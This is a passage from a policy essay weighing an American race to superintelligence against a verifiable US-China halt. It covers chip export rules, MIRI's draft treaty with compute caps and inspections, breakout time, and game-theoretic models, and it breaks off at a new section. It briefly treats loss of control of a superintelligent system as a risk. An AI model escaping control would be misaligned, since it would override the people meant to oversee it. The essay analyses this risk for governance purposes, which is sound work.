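Chinese companies also kept up by renting chips. American rules restricted shipments of the best chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from using the same chips over the internet. Singapore-based Megaspeed has provided computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

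A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this loophole. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires everyone except qualifying American companies to get a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government thinks they might end up in China. Overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, Tang adds.

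Losing rented chips could matter a great deal. If it doubled the time between a Chinese laboratory's major releases from six months to a year, and each release brought the same improvement as before, the laboratory would fall about six months further behind its old pace every year. But the rule requires licenses for rentals rather than banning them, and nobody can have measured its effect after about two weeks.

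On this evidence, China could probably join a race and stay close for as long as it could copy American models and rent American chips. It would have more trouble winning with only its own resources. A Chinese government that understood this might concentrate on theft and sabotage.

### Katzke and Futerman's internal critique

The objections so far have been to the assumptions behind a race. Katzke and Futerman accept those assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would still be a mistake. They assume that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. A state would then have to get past three dangers to win, and each comes from the beliefs that made it want to race.

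If superintelligence can defeat nuclear deterrence, an American project threatens the survival of China and Russia. Either might attack data centers or chip factories before the project finishes, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. An attack could lead to nuclear war, but the attacker might hope to keep the conflict limited and prefer that risk to permanent defeat. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which losing countries regularly resorted to military force.

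They consider three ways the United States might avoid this and find a problem with each. China might not realize what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its progress, but the size of the data centers makes that unlikely. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but that would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety. Spying doesn't remove the difficulty, because the United States can't keep its lead if China can steal the research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

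**Loss of control.** Katzke and Futerman argue that someone who believes in a decisive advantage should think loss of control both more harmful and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. It would be more harmful because, by assumption, the system could defeat the armed forces of a superpower, including the country that built it. It would be more likely because a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely quickly, and methods of control might not keep up. Racing makes this worse by moving people and money from safety to capabilities.

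Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests meant to show when a system has become too dangerous. Those tests are of little use to a project that can't risk stopping. Racing also gives researchers less time to use each generation of AI for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long with each model before a more capable one replaces it.

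A system that could overpower every foreign army would also give the few people who controlled it an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in their own country, which could end democracy there. Katzke and Futerman think a race makes this more dangerous, because a national project would have to work quickly and secretly, without public input.

The critique exposes a serious problem with Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the American lead for safety work. The plan requires a lead of many months, so that the project can pause when it finds something alarming, but a lead that large gives China the strongest reason to attack. A smaller lead might leave China willing to keep competing, but it would leave little time for a pause. An advocate of the plan has to believe either that some lead is large enough for safety work but small enough, or secret enough, not to provoke an attack, or that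 the United States could deter or survive one.

The claim about pre-emptive attack is the weakest part of the critique. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are well informed, but Rendall and colleagues suggest that Chinese leaders may remain skeptical for a long time. If those leaders were only half convinced, they might worry enough about an American project to copy it, but not enough to bomb it.

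Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that superintelligence would be decisive. They describe a "triple risk" of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. People who want to race give surprisingly little attention to the risk of losing. The United States might not win, and if it drew China into a race and lost, it would have helped bring about the outcome it feared. They also think a race would encourage governments to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Rivals would probably misjudge each other's strength too, because they can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

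### If China races anyway

Advocates of a national project can accept most of this and reply that refusing to race wouldn't remove the danger. If China builds superintelligence alone, the world still risks losing control of it, and the United States also faces a rival with a decisive advantage.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as losing control, they will choose the 10% risk, even though they might destroy humanity.

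The result depends heavily on treating loss of control and Chinese domination as equally bad. Suppose instead that losing control counts as a harm of 1 and Chinese domination as 0.5, and that China also has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. The expected harm from holding back is then 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 0.11, barely more than the 0.10 from building. A 2% chance that the American project would cause a war as bad as losing control would make holding back the better choice. But if China were 80% likely to build superintelligence, the expected harm from holding back would be 0.44, and building would look much better.

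So the reply is good if China is very likely to go ahead whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They call that certainty unrealistic and argue that a state that holds back makes its rivals substantially less likely to race.

American restraint might also slow China down, because Chinese laboratories learn from American models and spies may steal American research. That is why Harris and Harris want better security before faster progress.

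The reply also compares racing with only one alternative, in which one country holds back alone. Katzke and Futerman want both the United States and China to hold back under an agreement that each can verify. In their example, restraint would be the safer choice for the United States if the chance of China secretly building superintelligence fell below 10%.

### Whether a national project would start the race

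Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the United States races, Chinese leaders could conclude that they must race too to avoid being dominated, and that mutual restraint is impossible even if it isn't. The United States would then cite the Chinese effort as proof that it had been right to start racing.

Words alone don't seem to have had this effect so far. A congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still did not think China was obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. China may have noticed that the United States was not acting on this talk very consistently. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on highly capable chips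 and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions.

An actual national project would be much harder to dismiss. If Congress spent trillions of dollars, merged the leading laboratories and moved their researchers to a guarded site, Chinese officials would learn that the American government expected superintelligence soon and considered it worth almost any expense. Aschenbrenner expects governments to compete fiercely once they believe this. His view implies that announcing The Project would probably start a Chinese crash program, or speed up one already under way.

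The announcement would matter less if China was going to reach the same conclusion anyway. Chinese officials can read METR's public assessment, and they may already see American companies as part of the American state. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. If Beijing already thinks this way, a formal project would change its view of American intentions less than it would change Americans' views.

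One argument is that racing openly could make war less likely. Sarah Kreps, in another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states can only guess at each other's abilities and plans. A faster and more transparent race might shorten that period and give both sides a clearer picture of the risks. But a national project designed to keep out Chinese spies would not be transparent, so China would know it existed but have to guess how far it had got.

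The United States could try to reassure China by promising not to use superintelligence to threaten its survival. This promise has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's offer, since a dominant country could break it with few consequences and the next president might not feel bound by it. Patell and Guest add that power may change even people who made the promise sincerely. They suggest also making domination difficult in practice, for instance by building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow, or by using hardware that prevents some capabilities.

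Even modest reassurance from such measures may be enough to keep Chinese leaders from attacking if they doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or expect to catch up eventually. Those leaders would be harder to reassure if the American government justified its project, as Aschenbrenner does, by saying that whoever gets superintelligence first will be able to dominate everyone else.

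## Whether a halt could be verified and enforced

In Katzke and Futerman's example, restraint was the safer choice for the United States only if the chance of China secretly building superintelligence was below 10%. China would want similar confidence about the United States. Neither government would take the other's word, so a halt depends on whether inspectors and spies could detect a secret project and whether anyone could act in time to stop it.

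The most obvious target for inspectors is a large training run, which takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors would also have to find hidden chips, because, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a cheater can get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. Research that lowers the computing power a dangerous model needs is the hardest to detect. It may involve only a few people, and it makes every hidden chip more useful.

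MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, has rules for all three. They describe their numbers as best guesses that would need further study.

### Caps on training

The draft limits the total FLOP in a training run:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any run above 10²² FLOP needs advance approval.

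The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. The main cap is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model as of August 2025.

The cap on further training is stricter because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall those models, but they may be able to prevent major upgrades. Further training can improve a model a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which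 a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

### Finding the chips

A limit on training can't be enforced unless inspectors know where the chips are, so the draft requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register with locations and serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken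 chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The drafters chose 16 chips partly because a cluster that small would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table applies the same speed assumptions to larger clusters and includes the drafters' judgment of how easily governments could find each one.

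| H100-equivalents | How easy to find | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A government that hid 1,000 chips, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, could break the main cap in less than two weeks, but a training run a hundred times larger would take about three years. Finishing that run in a few months would require around 10,000 chips, and the drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center of that size from its buildings and power use. So the search for chips would probably catch an attempt to train a very large model but could easily miss a smaller violation. Whether that is good enough depends on how much compute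 a dangerous model needs.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because a few companies dominate their supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed for them. Two or three companies dominate the specialized memory these chips use. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data center. China's own chip industry is the main exception, and inspectors would need access to its factories too.

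A cheater might also spread a training run over hundreds of small clusters in different places. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together or have fast enough connections, but inspectors would still have to detect that the chips were linked. That is one reason the draft bans research on decentralized training.

### Checking what the chips do

The halt would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running a model). Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require cables that are fast enough for inference but too slow for training. They could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of an operator's declared work to check that the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator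 would have to switch the chips off.

Continuous inspection of this kind has precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips only run permitted models and checking that training stays within agreed limits. Checking training is arguably harder, but it lets some training continue. MIRI's draft needs both checks because it permits medium-sized training runs.

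Neither check reveals what a permitted model is working on. A model that writes better training algorithms looks much like one that writes ordinary software, which matters more now that AI is speeding up AI research. The drafters didn't know how hard monitoring inference would be, and warned that it could become impossible if AI kept improving.

Company records could help, but they would have to be very accurate. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work for auditors. They conclude that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. An error that size might be acceptable for checking that a company has shifted most of its chips away from capabilities research, but it is far too large for verifying a halt.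 A company with a million H100-equivalents that concealed 6% of them would have 60,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about three weeks.

### Which methods are ready

Governments could already carry out a crude halt. The drafters think they could locate the large data centers within days or weeks, and inspectors can check that a building full of chips has no power. Keeping data centers running under reliable supervision would require new technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who reviews the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, similarly concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy, so a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

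*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 assessment, explains why progress has been slow. A government might order chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to deceive the inspectors together, a problem that ordinary computer security rarely has to deal with. As of early 2025, most of the specific problems were getting little or no work. One promising kind of secure hardware received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and funders expected to give another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. The assessment recommends building and testing prototypes, having intelligence agencies or other top experts try to break them, and only then manufacturing them in quantity.

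The MIRI drafters take their timeline from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues. It estimated that developing monitoring features inside chips that could withstand secret cheating by a capable government would take two to five years, though less secure versions might be ready in months. The drafters knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so they kept the estimate of two to five years. Installing the features in existing chips might take another one or two years. On that schedule, even an energetic program begun in 2025 would not have had secure chips in wide use before 2028.

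More people are now working on the problem, though Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, still describes them as a small group of engineers. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which says that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. It is encouraging that researchers from both countries can agree on what to test, since neither government is likely to trust a monitoring device designed only by the other.

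Researchers have not yet settled how to combine the separate verification methods to enforce a global pause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this basic question among its topics for future work.

### How a fixed cap loses its force

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs would weaken each year if researchers kept finding better algorithms, even if inspectors found every chip and caught every run above the cap. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, after three years a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have taken more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty began.

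The drafters had assumed a slower rate of threefold a year, which gives factors of 3, 9 and 27 after one, two and three years. But even at that rate, their proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is already out of date. By December 2026, 16 months after the August 2025 models they used as a reference, a run at the cap would be equivalent to one of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, or about 10²⁵ at the sixfold rate. Both figures are above the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek-V3 used, which the drafters had meant to stay below.

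Strong models also need less compute than many people thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP. Radar Digital reports that some of these models set performance records and that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss strong models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended regulating large developers' models from 10²⁵ FLOP.

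The pseudonymous forum writer backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov added that what matters is how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

Falling compute requirements would weaken MIRI's draft treaty but not defeat it, because its cap is 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under that cap in about two years and seven months, and one that needs 10²⁵ would fit in about fifteen months. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have stopped few of the Claude models released in 2026.

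Governments could keep lowering the cap to compensate, but it would soon be too low for inspectors to enforce. To offset three years of sixfold annual progress, they would have to lower it from 10²⁴ to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to escape registration, could perform that much computation in three or four days.

### Limits on research

The draft is therefore meant to stop the algorithms from improving. It would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on decentralized training, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue if it didn't make AI more capable in general. An international office would decide which restricted work to forbid and which to allow under supervision.

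The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to building the most advanced models. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Governments would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. After the Cold War, the United States took a related approach by helping to fund an international center that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so they would have less reason to sell their skills.

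Interviews would probably expose a large secret laboratory, because dozens of people would have to keep quiet and some of them might fear what they were building. The drafters admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to catch. Interviews would also be less useful if AI did the research. If a laboratory could assign the work to thousands of copies of an existing model, few employees would need to know about it, leaving few people who could be interviewed or defect. A research ban in 2027 would therefore depend heavily on monitoring inference, the check that the drafters were least sure about.

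Even an imperfect ban might slow algorithmic progress considerably, because researchers would have fewer colleagues, no open publication and fewer chips for experiments. The cap might also make some discoveries less useful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods pay off only in large training runs and make little difference to small ones, or even make them worse. In an example with invented numbers, one method makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Davidson guesses that this effect only slightly slows progress at companies whose training compute stays constant. But MIRI's cap would cut the largest runs by a factor of a hundred or more, so methods developed for those runs might lose much of their value.

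The sixfold rate is therefore too high for a halt that restricts research effectively. If research continues despite the halt, the rate could be too low, because McCandlish thinks AI progress may speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even without much larger training runs.

### Responding to a violator

If a government suspected another of cheating, it would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Council could then order an inspection, and the accused government would have to open the site within 24 hours. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions.

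As a last resort, any party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, or was about to, could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

An attack, unlike an inspection, doesn't need the Council's consensus. If the United States or China vetoed an inspection of its own site, the other could treat the refusal as evidence and attack. The drafters hope that short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but a dispute between the two main parties could escalate quickly from a refused inspection to a military crisis.

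### Breakout time

Enforcement works only if it is faster than cheating. Breakout time is the interval between the first cheating that others could detect and the completion of a dangerous AI system. A halt can stop a determined cheater only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop the project < breakout time

Suppose other governments need three months to notice a secret project, one month to agree on what it is and two months to disable it. They will succeed if breakout takes a year and fail if it takes four months.

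Nobody knows the breakout time, but it depends mainly on what the cheater has when it starts. A state with no AI chips would need to build chip factories, which could take a decade or more. A state that expelled the inspectors from a data center with 100,000 chips could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 12 days. The draft's procedure for questions and inspections would take about half of that time, even if the Council decided at once. But a run of that size would produce something like a 2026 model, which the state would still have to develop into superintelligence. If that took years of human research, others would have plenty of time to respond. If the state already had models that could automate the research, it might take less than a year, based on Aschenbrenner's estimate of how fast an intelligence explosion could be.

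Sanctions would probably be too slow in that case, and only sabotage or an attack could work in time. The threat of an attack is fairly credible against a small country that the United States and China both want to stop. It is much less credible between those two, because both have nuclear weapons.

The drafters considered destroying the world's AI chips to lengthen breakout time, but decided the gain wasn't clearly worth losing the use of existing AI. They prefer to gather the chips where they can easily be watched and disabled. The Council could also limit how many new chips countries make each year and might be able to shut chips down remotely.

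Leaving the chips in place has another advantage, which bears on Aschenbrenner's argument that treaties become less stable near complete disarmament. If every state destroyed its chips, the first to rebuild them would stay ahead for years. If every state kept them, a cheater could expect only a short lead, because the others could restart their programs soon after discovering the cheating. That might deter a government that wanted to win a race. But if a state cheated anyway, the treaty would end with several countries racing at once, which MIRI would consider a terrible outcome.

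### START I and North Korea

The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good example of arms control that held. It required each country to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads and deploy no more than 6,000. The two countries didn't need to trust each other much, because they told each other where their weapons were, shared nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years.

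Aschenbrenner could accept all of that. Both countries kept so many warheads that minor cheating would have gained them almost nothing. The treaty shows that rivals will accept intrusive inspections, but not that they could keep an agreement under which a single hidden project might be decisive.

North Korea's nuclear program is a closer test of that, because the country started with no bombs and gained a great deal from its first few. In 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection after member states supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium production, but North Korea refused. It froze part of its program for several years in return for aid, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

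Inspectors raised the alarm 13 years before North Korea's first nuclear test, so the failure was in enforcement. The United States considered an attack in 1994 but feared a war that could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. A longer breakout time wouldn't have helped much, because other governments were not willing to accept the risks of stopping the project.

Treaty advocates can answer that if governments expected superintelligence to kill everyone, they would sacrifice much more to stop a violator and have less reason to cheat. Aschenbrenner is right that a halt would be unstable if governments expected to control superintelligence and a breakout could succeed within months, but he is too quick to assume both. If governments stopped while superintelligence still required years of forbidden research, they would have far more time to find a cheater than his argument allows.

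### The cost of waiting for better inspections

Short timelines make it much harder to prepare for a halt. START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation, while Aschenbrenner now expects superintelligence in 2028. Even if the United States and China signed a treaty early in 2027, they would need about four months just to register their chips, and secure monitoring hardware might not be ready before superintelligence arrived.

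Waiting for that hardware could make the inspectors' job harder. Two more years of sixfold annual progress would make every hidden chip 36 times as useful for training. Factories would also have made more chips by then. Governments that had started taking superintelligence seriously might have built secret data centers, which the drafters thought probably didn't exist in 2025. Better models would also shorten breakout time, since a cheater could use them to automate more of its research.

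A treaty signed soon would therefore probably have to start with the crude methods. Governments would shut down many of the largest data centers and let them reopen as monitoring improved. This would be easier to verify than the halt in MIRI's draft but much more disruptive, because companies and the public would lose many of the AI services that the draft was meant to preserve. Governments could reduce the disruption by paying for monitoring prototypes and joint tests now, before they agree on whether to halt.

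## How these beliefs combine into a choice

The choice between a treaty and a national project seems to depend most on how likely people think superintelligence is to end in catastrophe. The participant in the 2024 discussion who thought a 5% risk favored the project and a 90% risk favored the treaty called this the crux. *The Leopold Model*, an analysis of Aschenbrenner's essays, identifies the same crux. It agrees with him that pushing ahead without solving alignment ends in disaster, but argues that his path would lead there too often.

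The participant doubted that the two sides' estimates would converge soon, because each side's arguments depend so heavily on what it already believed. So it helps to know how much the other beliefs can change the answer, especially for the many people whose estimates lie between 5% and 90%.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an American official is choosing between racing and first trying for a treaty. The numbers here are invented only to show how the beliefs interact. The official scores a catastrophe at 0 and a superintelligence under American control at 1. A superintelligence under a rival's control scores 0.3, and a lasting halt scores 0.8, because the world survives but gives up some benefits.

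If the United States races, it has an 80% chance of beating its rival. If it tries for a treaty and fails, the delay lowers its chance of winning to 60%. The race that follows is also more hurried, which adds five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The official multiplies each outcome's score by its probability and adds the results to get an expected score.

With a 5% risk of catastrophe:

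- Racing scores 0.95 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.817.
- A failed treaty attempt scores 0.90 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.648.
- An attempt with a 10% chance of success scores 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.648, or about 0.66.

Racing is clearly better. No chance of success would be high enough to change this, because even a guaranteed halt scores only 0.8.

With a 90% risk:

- Racing scores 0.10 × 0.86 = 0.086.
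- A failed attempt scores 0.05 × 0.72 = 0.036.
- An attempt with a 10% chance of success scores 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.036, or about 0.11.

The attempt is now better than racing, although it will probably fail. The two options are equally good when the attempt's chance of success is (0.086 − 0.036) / (0.8 − 0.036), or about 6.5%.

So the participant's remark holds at both extremes. Between them, the official's choice also depends on how likely a treaty is to succeed. If failure always adds five percentage points to the risk, a treaty attempt needs an 86% chance of success to be the better choice when the risk is 10%, a 48% chance when it is 25%, and a 22% chance when it is 50%. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% falls in this range. Two people who both put the risk at 25% could reasonably disagree about racing because one thinks a treaty has a 60% chance of success and the other thinks it has a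 20% chance.

### Changing the values

The official might also score the outcomes differently. This table shows the lowest chance of success at which a treaty attempt is as good as racing. "Never" means even a guaranteed halt would score worse than racing.

| Scores | 5% risk | 25% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (rival win 0.3, halt 0.8) | Never | 48% | 6.5% |
| Rival win 0 | 85% | 47% | 6.5% |
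| Rival win 0.7 | Never | 48% | 6.6% |
| Halt 0.5 | Never | Never | 11% |
| Halt 0.95 | 56% | 32% | 5.5% |
| Rival win 0.9, halt 0.98 | 58% | 20% | 5.4% |

Someone who believes the risk is 90% can mostly ignore these differences, since the required chance stays between about 5% and 11%.

Beliefs about how bad a Chinese victory would be affect the choice less than one might expect. Fear of China makes a failed treaty look worse, but it does the same to racing, because the United States loses the race one time in five. At a 5% risk, an official who considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction has more reason to want a halt than one who would find it tolerable, provided the halt is very likely to succeed.

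The value of a halt matters much more. One official might score it at 0.5 because it would mean decades without new medicines, under a government that watches every data center. That official would race at a 25% risk even if China had already agreed to stop. Another might score it at 0.95 because they expect a halt only to postpone the benefits. For that official, attempting a treaty is reasonable even at a 5% risk, if the attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding.

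The last row is for someone who thinks extinction is so much worse than anything else that the other outcomes look nearly alike. That person would accept a 20% chance of a treaty at a 25% risk. An official who cares mainly about national power would not, even if the two agreed on every fact.

### The cost of a failed treaty

The example assumes that failure makes a catastrophe only slightly more likely. That might be true of a treaty that nobody signs, but one that collapses after several years could do much more harm. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines a proposed deal that would pause improvements in AI software while countries kept building chips. If the deal broke down, they would have far more chips than before, along with algorithms that the deal had kept them from using. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year might take a couple of weeks. China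 would also have caught up on chips and algorithms, so it would be more likely to win.

As Forethought points out, this matters little to someone who is already nearly certain of extinction. In the example, if the risk were 90% and a failed treaty made catastrophe certain, the attempt would still be worthwhile with a chance of success above 11%, because racing leaves only a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the risk were 10% and failure raised it to 50%, the treaty would need a 94% chance of success, up from 86%.

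Treaty advocates with moderate estimates of the risk therefore have a strong reason to care about how an agreement might end. They should prefer one that limits both chips and algorithms, as MIRI's draft tries to do, because the race that followed its collapse would be less dangerous.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

The official's estimate of a treaty's chances depends partly on what China wants, and China is making a similar calculation about the United States. People who think a treaty is hopeless often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

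*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, but a country that has them alone can take 2 from the other. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B doesn't build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't build** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

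If B doesn't build, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by holding back. A therefore does better by building in either case, and so does B. They both end up with −1, although both would have had 0 if neither had built. A promise not to build doesn't change this incentive unless someone can punish a country for breaking it.

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, which is also called a stag hunt. They give these payoffs as an illustration:

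| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, because racing would expose it to war and loss of control for a smaller reward. If China races, the United States does better by racing. The outcome is therefore stable if both hold back or if both race. Neither country wants to cheat on a treaty, but each might do so out of fear that the other will.

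Which table fits depends on the chance that the winner loses control. Let W be the gain from winning the race, D the harm from a catastrophe, and q the chance that the winner loses control. If a country races while its rival has stopped, it can expect (1 − q)W − qD. If it stops too, it gets 0. Stopping is better when

q > W / (W + D)

The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post uses this result to answer Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who wrote that restraint makes sense only if the risk is "well north of 50%". Ash argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but if safety advocates are right, building a superintelligence is the same as using it. A country that holds back would therefore have nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheats.

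The formula is useful for checking Ash's number, but it doesn't address his worry about a rival that is still racing. It leaves out how bad losing would be, because it assumes the rival has already stopped. In Katzke and Futerman's table, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that China will too, which is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still work. But if being left behind meant permanent domination, and so scored −10 instead of 0, the United States would need to be at least 58% confident that China would hold back. The game would still be a trust dilemma.

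The post also assumes that a halt has no downside. In the official's example it has one, and at a 5% risk the United States prefers a race (0.817) to a guaranteed halt (0.8). The United States therefore doesn't want the treaty at all, so the situation is neither kind of dilemma. If China used the same scores for its own victories and defeats, it would expect only 0.95 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.42, from the race and would much prefer the halt. The country that expects to win may therefore be harder to persuade.

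RAND, an American research organization, has published a similar model that allows the country in second place to gain something. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. Getting AGI first is worth A and getting it second is worth B. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than half. Any acceleration costs both countries c in added risk. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

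(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is a country's gain from accelerating alone, which is the increase in its chance of coming first multiplied by the value of coming first. If A is 1, B is 0.3 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. When the loss from the added risk is larger than this gain, the race becomes a coordination game with the same two stable outcomes as Katzke and Futerman's. Somebody always builds AGI in this model, so it is better evidence about an agreement to slow down than about a halt. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, also finds that adding catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

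### A model with four outcomes

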